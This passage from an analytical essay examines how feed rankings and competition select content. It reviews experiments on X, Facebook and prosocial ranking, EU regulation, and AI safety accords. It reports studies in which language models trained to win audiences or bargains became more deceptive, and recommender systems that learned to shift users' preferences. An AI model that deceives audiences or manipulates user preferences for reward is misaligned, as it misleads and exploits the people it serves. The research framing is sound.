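In these models, whether content declines or corrects itself depends mostly on whether the harm reaches whoever decides what gets copied. A viewer who wastes an evening on poor videos has a reason to search for better ones next time, and a platform that bores people loses advertising money. Both can respond to the harm, provided that some good content is left and telling it from bad doesn't take too much effort. A user who reposts an unfair attack on the opposing political party suffers almost nothing from that one repost, even if everyone dislikes the platform that such reposts create. When AI models keep a failing community's ideas in circulation, the community's failure no longer affects whether those ideas are copied.

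None of these models includes an irreversible loss of control. The collapse described by Chujyo and colleagues comes closest, because no provider or viewer can escape it alone, but someone outside the market could reverse it. In the example with a low search cost, a platform could pay two of the 20 providers to make good videos and five of the 100 viewers to look for them. That would take the market past its tipping point, and after a while the platform could stop paying. If the search cost were higher than any possible gain from searching, the platform would have to lower it first, for instance by labelling the good videos.

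The equations don't include this platform, a government or voters. They treat the search cost, the pay and the rules of the feed as fixed, and don't let the content affect anyone's ability to change them. A model of losing control would need such an effect. For example, poor content might make people worse at judging content, so that the search cost rises as quality falls, or the politicians who could regulate a feed might depend on it to get elected. Both effects seem possible, but simulating users can't show whether they are strong enough in the real world to stop people from correcting the problem.

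## What experiments on feeds and audience competition show

Language models may be poor stand-ins for people, but researchers have also experimented on people who use real platforms. Some of this work tests whether a ranking algorithm changes what users think and do, and the evidence here is much better. Other work tests whether the algorithm changes what creators make. This matters more for selection, because a feed can drift far over the years only if creators adapt to it.

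### Seven weeks on X

The best test so far took place on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other, the default, used an algorithm that moved some of these posts up, hid others and added posts from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active users in the United States for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), assigned each at random to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They ran the experiment without the company's help, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

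Before the study, 1,206 of these people used the chronological feed and 3,759 used the algorithmic one, so the study was in effect two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
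|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Priorities that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those on the right is. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the true effect on priorities could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so the 3.7-point difference represents roughly ten people. Combining all the questions about policy and current events gives stronger evidence. On that index, switching the algorithm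 on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, about enough to move someone from the middle of the group past 5% of the others.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel about their own party than about the other one. The algorithm does seem to have changed opinions about the news, mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure that the effect was concentrated in those groups.

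### Why switching it off did nothing

The accounts that people follow probably explain much of the difference. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred participants. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists, 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones.

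Some people who came across these activists began to follow them, and nearly all of the increase in follows was for conservative activists. Posts from accounts people follow also appear in their chronological feeds. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had chosen long before.

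Another possible explanation is that the starting groups contained different kinds of people. Random assignment makes comparisons fair within each group, but not between the groups. People who had actively chosen a chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results, but the groups may also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as how much people like to be in control.

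During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the changes significantly affected what people saw and how much they engaged with it, but had no notable effect on their political attitudes. One experiment replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed. Another, described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, cut posts from like-minded sources by a third for more than 23,000 people. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the project, thought people might be overstating social media's role in polarization, but added that it could still have created polarization in the past.

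These experiments turned off the feed algorithm for people who had probably used it for years, which may not undo any effect it had already had on their views. The half of the X study that did the same also found no effect. Nobody seems to have run the other half, turning the algorithm on for people who weren't using it, on Facebook, so it remains unclear whether Facebook's algorithm changed anyone's views in the first place. Feeds can also influence affective polarization, which rose and fell when researchers moved hostile political posts up or down for 1,256 users of X, as The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports.

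The X study found a mild kind of persistence. Users could unfollow an account with one click, but they had to want to, and they had presumably come to like what they were reading.

### Rankings that learn from their readers

Each participant in the X study was one user among millions, so their clicks hardly affected the ranking. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site where readers did affect the ranking. Each visitor saw ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions. The visitor clicked on one, read it, and could say they would like or share it. The next visitor saw the articles reordered based on these responses.

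In the neutral version, each click earned an article one point and everybody saw the same list. In the engagement version, a like or share earned the article another hundred points, and there were separate lists for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers. Altogether 1,534 people took part, and each ranking developed over about 250 visits.

Left- and right-leaning readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often with the engagement version than with the neutral one, and the extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist articles. The neutral version placed centrist articles at an average position of 2.4 out of ten. For right-leaning readers, the engagement version moved centrist articles down to 5.5 and extreme-right articles up to 3.2.

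This did not require anyone's views to change. In an earlier test, readers with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for other readers. The ranking gave each like or share more weight than a hundred ordinary clicks, so the articles that extreme readers liked moved up, and readers with less extreme views then found them near the top. Being ranked first had only a moderate effect. The researchers estimated that an article in first place drew a little over twice as many clicks as it would have in tenth place.

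The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so its results don't show which had the larger effect. In simulations, personalisation did. There were also only three rankings for each topic and version, too few for a statistical test that treats each ranking as one observation. Still, this is a fairly pure case of selection with real readers, because the ten articles never changed and no new ones were added.

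### What creators do about it

Outside the laboratory, people keep writing new articles. It is hard to test whether these will resemble the ones at the top, because a platform can easily show two users different feeds but can't easily give two writers separate audiences to write for.

The largest experiment on creators tested whether more attention makes them post more. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyses this test on 4.9 million Twitter users, in which the platform showed a random group's posts more prominently for two weeks. Most users barely reacted. Each additional like, reply or retweet kept the average user on the platform for about 8 seconds longer over the next two weeks. For the most responsive 1%, it was more than two minutes, and these users also posted more. Srinivasan (2023) found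 that Reddit users more than doubled their output for a month after one of their posts went viral. Adding AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts also made their authors write more.

Attention can therefore change the mix of posts even if nobody changes style, because the people who respond to it most write a growing share of the posts. Neither result shows whether anyone wrote differently to get more attention.

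*Social Approval Seeking and Misperceived Legitimization* (Goto and Tsuru, 2025) comes closer to that. A large Japanese question-and-answer site introduced tokens that worked like a "like" button, and three months later let users exchange them for coupons. Goto and Tsuru took a public social media profile as a sign that a user wanted approval, and compared users who had one with the rest. To rule out nastier questions as the cause of nastier answers, they looked at questions posted before each change and still open after it. The approval-seekers' answers became 0.22 standard deviations more toxic after the tokens arrived and 0.49 more toxic after the coupons did.

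Surprisingly, users who became more toxic received fewer likes overall, because they gained some from other toxic users but lost more from everyone else. They seem to have seen toxic answers with likes on the site's front page and concluded that most people approved. Like the firms Alchian described, which copy a lucky rival, people imitate what looks successful, and a platform's ranking determines which examples they see.

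People also pick up the tone of what they read. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment that hid toxic posts from users but did not filter what they wrote. The users' own posts then became less toxic. This effect belongs in the Price equation's transmission term because hiding the posts changed what people wrote, not how many copies a toxic post got.

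The best evidence that professionals adapt to a ranking comes from newspaper headlines. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, compared the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven large American newspapers between 2017 and 2024. Print headlines are a good baseline because feeds don't determine who sees them. The online headlines used more partisan language. They were mostly more liberal than the print headlines, but at *The Wall Street Journal* they were more conservative. After Facebook announced on 19 July 2022 that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content, the slant of the online headlines promptly moved closer to that of the print headlines, but their emotional tone did not.

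This is a much better design than comparing newspapers over time, but it relies on a single date for every newspaper, so something else that happened that summer could have contributed. Shen also estimates that Facebook's algorithm had roughly tripled the reward for slant, and that about 90% of the extra slant online would disappear without that increase. These estimates depend on a model of how readers, the algorithm and editors behave, so they are less certain than the shift itself.

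If Shen is right, the newspapers changed back almost at once, whereas users of X kept following the accounts they had found. The difference makes sense because an editor writes new headlines every day and has no reason to stick with a style that has stopped working.

A better-known case provides weaker evidence. Early in 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, which in practice rewarded comments and reshares. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal documents quoting an email from Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, who complained that a post that had set readers arguing about race did very well while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Political parties told Facebook that the change had "forced them to skew negative" (Newser, *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*).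 Facebook's researchers concluded that parties and publishers were shifting towards outrage (Political Wire, *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity*, 2021).

These people knew their own field, and parties in several countries said much the same. But a party that has run a nasty campaign has a motive to blame the algorithm. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, found that the 2018 change had no measurable effect on traffic from Facebook to 136 news sites over the next two months. An earlier, less well-known change, which demoted posts that begged for likes, seems to have cut that traffic by about 14%. Steady traffic doesn't prove that content stayed the same, since a publisher might have kept its readers only by publishing angrier stories.

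### Language models that compete for an audience

Researchers can observe adaptation more easily in a language model than in a newspaper, because they can train the model on an audience's choices and compare it with its earlier version. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

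For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another language model simulated twenty people, who each said which version they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the first model on only the winning version. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, the trained model competed against the untrained one, and a stronger model checked the texts for falsehoods. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

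The table shows the results for text feedback.

| | Contests won against the untrained model | Texts with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

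El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Counting both training methods, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons.

The paper's summary makes the results sound more dramatic. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in deception, and the one with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. "Sales" here means contests won in front of a simulated audience, but real people also preferred one trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 cases.

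Two rows don't fit this explanation well. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful but won hardly any more contests, so perhaps the training itself made the model careless and competition had little to do with it. Training the same models on versions picked at random would help settle this. In the other row, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

The rest looks like selection toward a result no one was aiming for. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Buyers like soft silicone, and the simulated audience apparently had no description to check the claim against. In the simulations of evolving AI, too, harmful traits could spread when whoever did the selecting couldn't tell them from good ones. The sales advantage exists only against rivals that haven't had the same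 training, so it disappears once every seller trains its model this way, though the false claims remain.

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication, and results from related tasks are mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training models to get the best deal for themselves made them more deceptive bargainers, even though the training didn't directly reward deception. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models that competed for contracts lied in most cases without any encouragement. Telling them that deception was allowed made them lie more, but they didn't win more often. A short run of reinforcement learning in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) produced no clear change in how often a model lied. Competition for an audience can make models less honest, but how often it does probably depends on whether lying helps them win and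 on who can check their claims.

### When changing the user would pay

A ranking algorithm could also adapt by changing the audience instead of the content. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on what its makers train it to do. Mummalaneni and colleagues describe the score that Twitter used at the time of their experiment as

score = P(user engages with the post, given that the user sees it),

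with the highest scores at the top. Like the ranking on the imaginary video platform, this score takes no account of later effects.

A system rewarded for visits over a whole year could gain by changing the viewer's tastes. Suppose a viewer is slightly more likely to click on a cooking video than on a football transfer rumour, but people who get hooked on rumours come back five times a day. The click predictor would show the cooking video, while the long-run system, acting as an agent with respect to the viewer's tastes, would do better by showing rumours until the viewer cared about them.

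Researchers worked out much of this before they had a real example. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues asked whether a program trained only to predict the next response could learn to change its users. In their toy examples, this tended to happen when an outer process compared several copies of the program over a longer period and kept the most successful. In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues trained recommender systems on simulated users and showed that a reward for long-run engagement could lead a system to shift users' preferences in ways that increased that reward.

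Deployed systems still mostly resemble the click predictor. De Pasquale and colleagues write that systems usually predict engagement and sort by it. Optimising for long-term satisfaction is difficult because the relevant data are sparse and arrive late, and reinforcement learning methods are "not yet widely deployed". There are exceptions. In 2023 engineers at the Chinese video app Kuaishou reported that they had deployed a system trained to shorten the time before users came back.

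Some ranking systems also account for their effect on creators. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes a live system that estimates how much each creator's future posting depends on getting a response, and ranks posts partly by that estimate. Such a system is an agent with respect to how much people post, but not what they say.

The distinction between the two kinds of ranker is blurred because people also choose which rankers to keep. If a company tests two click predictors for two months and keeps the one whose users returned more often, it is selecting for effects on habits, even though neither predictor takes habits into account. After enough rounds, the surviving predictor might be good at forming habits for reasons nobody could find in its code.

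An algorithm that only predicts what people will respond to can change their habits too. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce nighttime phone use. Late-night use went up by 14.75%, the opposite of what the managers wanted. The campaign had shown people content that the algorithm wouldn't normally have shown them, and many turned out to want it. The algorithm learned from their response and kept recommending such content for weeks after the campaign ended. It didn't need to plan this effect to produce it. Because the platform had run the campaign as an experiment, it could see the mistake and was in a position to correct it.

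### What the experiments leave out

None of the effects on people's opinions is large, and results from the X study hint that they may level off. After seven weeks with the algorithm, Republican priorities made up 42.5% of the newcomers' choices, compared with 43.3% for people who had used it before the study and stayed on it. The two groups' views on Zelensky were almost identical. The groups differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the effect looks more like a one-time shift than one that keeps growing year after year. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but it falls far short of making people unable to influence outcomes.

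Someone may also have intended the effect. Elon Musk owned X during the study and endorsed Trump a year later, and Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. But they also cite a study that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content in 2016, years before Musk bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi thinks the shift in opinions may be a by-product of ranking for attention. The experiment can't distinguish an owner's deliberate influence from selection, because both would produce the same feed.

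Owners can adjust a feed or turn it off. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that Facebook made news less visible over that period. X's payment scheme had helped to reward clickbait, and X cut those payments in April 2026, according to TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026).

Using it has drawbacks, though. According to Newser's summary of the *Journal*'s reporting, Mark Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes to the 2018 ranking because he feared people would use Facebook less. Accounts can also adapt. *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, which followed 901 Italian Facebook accounts while Meta was reducing political content, found that extremist accounts gained visibility relative to others by posting more.

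The most serious gap is that these experiments don't show how ranking changes what people post. When an experiment moves one person to a chronological feed, everybody else goes on writing for the algorithm, so that person sees the same kinds of posts in a different order. If ten years of ranking had made political posts angrier, they would be angrier in both feeds, and comparing the feeds would not reveal the change. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out a similar problem with boosting creators. If the platform boosted everyone equally, the order of posts would stay the same and nobody would gain attention.

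D'Ignazi and colleagues connected readers to the ranking but kept the articles fixed. Shen observed writers responding to a ranking but couldn't assign it at random. Measuring the whole loop would require changing the ranking for an entire country or language, leaving others as they were, and following what people wrote and believed for several years, which only the platforms' owners could do.

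## Which interventions act on selection rather than on agents

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch suggests two ways to prevent a disaster like the Production Web. The agent-focused way is to ensure every AI system and company has a strong enough preference against pushing people aside. The agent-agnostic way is to ease the pressure to produce and give competitors more cooperative ways to deal with each other. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, but says it is still unclear how much pressure would be tolerable in a given industry.

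Acting on one agent at a time often fails because another can take over its role. Suppose the imaginary video platform bans the maker whose covers have the most startled faces. That maker's viewers still want something to watch, so the ranking shows them the covers with the next most startled faces, and other makers copy those instead.

The example of calm and angry posts shows how quickly a purge wears off. The two kinds again start in equal numbers, and each angry post leaves 1.2 copies for every copy a calm post leaves.

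| What moderators do | Angry share after 10 rounds | Angry share after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | Over 99% |
| Delete half of the angry posts once, at the start | 76% | 99% |
| Delete 90% of the angry posts once, at the start | 38% | 96% |
| Reduce the advantage from 1.2 to 1.1 | 72% | 95% |
| Reduce the advantage from 1.2 to 0.95 | 37% | 18% |

Deleting 90% of the angry posts once works well for ten rounds, but after thirty it has reduced them slightly less than a modest cut in their advantage would have. If moderators instead removed a sixth of the angry posts in every round, they would cancel the advantage exactly, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.

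Aligning a single system can still do a lot of good if that system does the selecting, as a ranking algorithm does, or if millions of people use it. OpenAI ended most of the trouble with spiral personas by removing one model. Aligning one system also helps if the safer version puts its owner at no disadvantage, because competitors then have no reason not to copy it. Critch mentions policy research on industries that have raced towards higher standards instead of lower ones.

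### Changing what a feed rewards

A ranking decides which posts find readers, so changing it is the most direct way to change what spreads. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds before they saw them. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of these:

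- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a liberal figure taking a typically conservative position.
- Diverse Approval replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
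- Add News inserted articles from 95 credible news organisations with a range of political views.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades, so the reduction was equal to roughly two and a half years of growth. Participants felt a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. Individually, only the ranking that also moved insults down and the one that added news had statistically significant effects.

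The researchers chose ten outcomes in advance, and three changed. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, three or more significant changes would occur only about 1% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain all three. But the rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy across party lines or support for political violence. Better feelings about the other party may not matter much if they don't lead to anything else.

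The less divisive feeds had little effect on how long people used the platforms. Participants spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that these two rankings may have removed posts that people valued.

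An earlier experiment with a different method found effects of about the same size. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Moving these posts down for a week made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and showing more of them made people 2.5 degrees colder. The study measured only feelings about the other party, so its figures aren't quite comparable with the 1.5 degrees above.

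Piccardi and colleagues found no measurable change in how much people used X or how often they liked and shared posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If this is true of X as a whole, the platform could rank hostile posts lower without losing much engagement.

Stray and colleagues expect a ranking to have a larger effect if a platform adopts it for everyone than it had through the extension. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Less polarized users also tend to share posts that are less polarizing, so a change in one user would affect what others see. Most importantly, journalists, politicians and other creators might start writing for the new ranking.

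Only the last of these acts on selection, and neither experiment could test it. Only a few thousand people had the extension, so a politician who posted an angry attack in October 2024 still reached nearly everyone the usual way. The experiments therefore show what happens when people read something different, but not how posts would change if anger no longer benefited the people who post it.

### How creators might respond

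Creators' responses might spoil the effect. If a platform rewarded compassion, campaign staff could learn to write attacks that sound compassionate, perhaps by expressing sorrow for the people the other party has betrayed. They could ask a language model for a hundred versions and post the one with the highest score. The ranking would then favour posts that its classifier wrongly labels as compassionate, much as selection by test score favoured harmful beliefs that looked good in Eicher's simulation.

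*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models creators who move towards the opinions of whoever watches them. If the recommender always shows people the creators closest to their own views, creators gather in clusters. Taking users' social networks into account produces fewer clusters but leaves users less satisfied. But the model defines satisfaction as closeness to what someone already thinks, so it counts any variety as a loss. Schüepp and colleagues also cite earlier work in which standard ways of adding variety to a feed failed to prevent polarization once creators could adapt. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated remedies had mixed results too.

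The model by Chen and colleagues suggests that taxing advertising to make attention less valuable could backfire. In the model, a platform can encourage creators either by paying them or by showing their posts to people who don't want them. It relies more on payment when advertising becomes more profitable, so a tax that made advertising less profitable would lead to more unwanted recommendations.

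Someone has to decide what a feed should reward. In the two experiments, academics and Google employees chose the targets, and language models scored the posts. Many users would object to a company scoring their politics for compassion, especially if the classifier made more mistakes about one side. Diverse Approval is meant to avoid this by looking for posts that both sides would value, but it might rank true but unpopular posts low. A platform could also let users choose among rankings from outside groups so that no single group sets the target, though many people might choose the feed that makes them angriest.

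### The law in Europe

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating feeds. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including those from recommender systems. The European Commission enforces the act and can fine a company up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover.

In 2026 the Commission used the DSA against what it calls addictive design. In February it provisionally found that features such as TikTok's endless stream of new videos could put people on "autopilot". TikTok called this "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission provisionally found Facebook and Instagram in breach as well (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

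A third finding, on 6 November, concerns selection more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. This finding is about how the ranking responds to clicks, whereas endless scrolling only affects how long people keep watching. If TikTok had to weaken that response, people who make such videos would have less reason to continue.

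All three findings are preliminary, and delay can leave a company better off even after a fine. If a feature adds profit equal to 2% of turnover every year, four years of that profit will exceed a fine of 6% of annual turnover. Acting against one platform at a time also gives its rivals an advantage until they face the same action. TikTok would have more reason to give up endless scrolling if Instagram had to do so on the same day.

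A general rule would solve this problem. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover every business that sells to consumers. This proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Its rules would apply a year after it enters into force.

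For autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks that reward daily use, the proposal mostly requires an off switch. The Commission considered having companies turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves, as cookie banners do. Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to have such features off until people chose them.

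The default matters even more for creators. Suppose a certain kind of video starts as half of all videos and has its 1.2-to-1 advantage only among viewers who use autoplay. If all viewers use autoplay, its share grows to 86% after ten rounds. If 5% of them turn autoplay off, the advantage falls to 1.19 and the share still reaches 85%, so an off switch may help the people who use it but hardly changes what creators make. If autoplay were off by default and only 20% of viewers turned it on, the advantage would be 1.04 and the share would reach only 60%.

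The proposal does more about companies that adapt to the rules. It bans a list of manipulative designs, such as fake notifications, and the Commission could add new ones without a new law. It also bans conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power to update the list and would extend it to unfair practices offline. Quick updates are a sensible response to selection, because companies will otherwise copy whatever trick the list leaves out, but they also let officials ban things with less debate.

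The definition of addictive design is also disputed. In a statement from the American technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), Patrick Grady argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. But a feature can harm people by wasting their time even if it doesn't cause a recognised illness. Grady also asks whether a rule against "compulsive" or "excessive" use would apply to books and television. The question is fair, since a gripping novel also keeps people up at night, but publishers can't test a thousand versions of a chapter on each reader.

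### Limiting what people and machines copy

Platforms and AI companies could make some things harder to copy instead of changing a ranking. A platform might limit how often people can share a post. But if people then share half as much of everything, the mix of shared posts stays the same. If they used to share 60 angry posts for every 50 calm ones, they would now share 30 for every 25, which is still a ratio of 1.2. The limit slows the trend and gives people more time to respond, but it doesn't change the trend's direction.

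A limit works better if it affects some messages more than others. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped people from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if the message had already passed through a long chain of forwards. The company soon reported that such forwards had fallen by 70%. The rule acts on whatever spreads fastest, and nobody has to judge whether a message is true, so it slows an urgent flood warning as much as a rumour.

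It is less clear that such limits change what people think. Stray and colleagues mention an experiment during the 2020 election that reduced resharing on Facebook and Instagram but had no effect on polarization. As in other feed experiments, however, nearly everyone else on the platform kept sharing as before.

Labels on AI-made content leave people free to copy it, so they help only if people act on them. Someone who wants a human opinion could skip labelled posts, which would make searching easier and might keep a market for good content from collapsing. But anyone who just wants a funny picture will probably ignore the label. Sahoo would also require AI companions, tutors and therapists to say that they are AI. This would prevent some deception, but most users with spiral personas already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

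People can remove labels by taking a screenshot or retyping the text. If platforms give labelled posts a smaller audience, the posts that spread will be the ones whose makers removed the label. Provenance records avoid part of this problem. A camera or newspaper attaches a digital signature that readers can check to its own work, and unsigned pictures get less trust. A forger has to break the signature instead of leaving out a label. But amateurs without the right equipment might find that nobody believes their real pictures.

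AI companies could also keep AI output, such as the spiral personas' manifestos, out of the training data for new models. If each manifesto leads to three new ones on average, a filter has to catch more than two thirds of them for their number to fall. Companies also have a commercial reason to filter, since Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original human data.

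A filter for AI writing is itself a form of selection, because it catches AI writing that sounds like AI and lets through what sounds most human. Sahoo proposes that outside auditors check the cultural mix of training data and that communities have a right to withhold their material. The audits could reveal that a model has learned mostly from English-language sources, but they would be less useful for finding a harmful idea that people had rewritten in their own words.

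### Easing the pressure on rivals

Companies and countries could also agree to compete less intensely, or governments could require companies to do so. A law that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, at least within one country.

Taxes can have a similar effect without a ban. If a company saves 5% of its costs by dropping human approval, a levy of 5% of costs on companies that drop it would remove the advantage. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI, with some of the money supporting human participation in important sectors. But companies would have a reason to avoid the levy by hiring one employee to approve everything without reviewing it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of evasion, and think companies will be more tempted the more value a rule makes them give up.

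Voluntary agreements could work too, but competition law may prohibit them. An agreement among rivals to train smaller models or release them later limits supply, as a cartel does. Lawmakers could exempt agreements on safety and still forbid any discussion of prices. They would have to define the exemption carefully, because established companies might call something a safety standard when its main effect is to keep out newcomers.

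Two recent agreements have done little to reduce the penalty for caution. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

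The accord helps a little, because if all six companies pay for auditors, none falls behind the other five by doing so. Audits could also make a later agreement to slow down easier to trust, because each company would have some evidence that the others were keeping to it. But safety teams and auditors cost little compared with delaying a model, and the accord's commitments don't require any company to delay one. A company that paused would still lose ground to the other five and to every developer outside the accord.

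The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, includes more countries but does even less about this penalty. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The alerts could still be useful, since companies are more likely to agree on a limit if they know their rivals have had the same frightening accident.

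Access to a large market can influence companies more than a declaration can. Sahoo suggests an international body through which countries would recognise each other's standards for AI that affects culture. A company that met the standards once could then sell in all of those countries, so compliance would bring it customers. This might work even if some countries stayed out, as long as the others formed a large enough market. It would do less to restrain armed forces, which don't depend on foreign customers.

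### Keeping institutions dependent on people

Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other measures, laws to keep economies and states dependent on people. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may do on their own in certain fields, and restrict their right to own assets or trade in markets.

However, a need for humans that exists only in law is weaker than the old, practical kind. A parliament that requires human judges can repeal the requirement whenever it becomes expensive, whereas a king who needed soldiers couldn't remove that need by changing the law. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such limits will probably be stopgaps.

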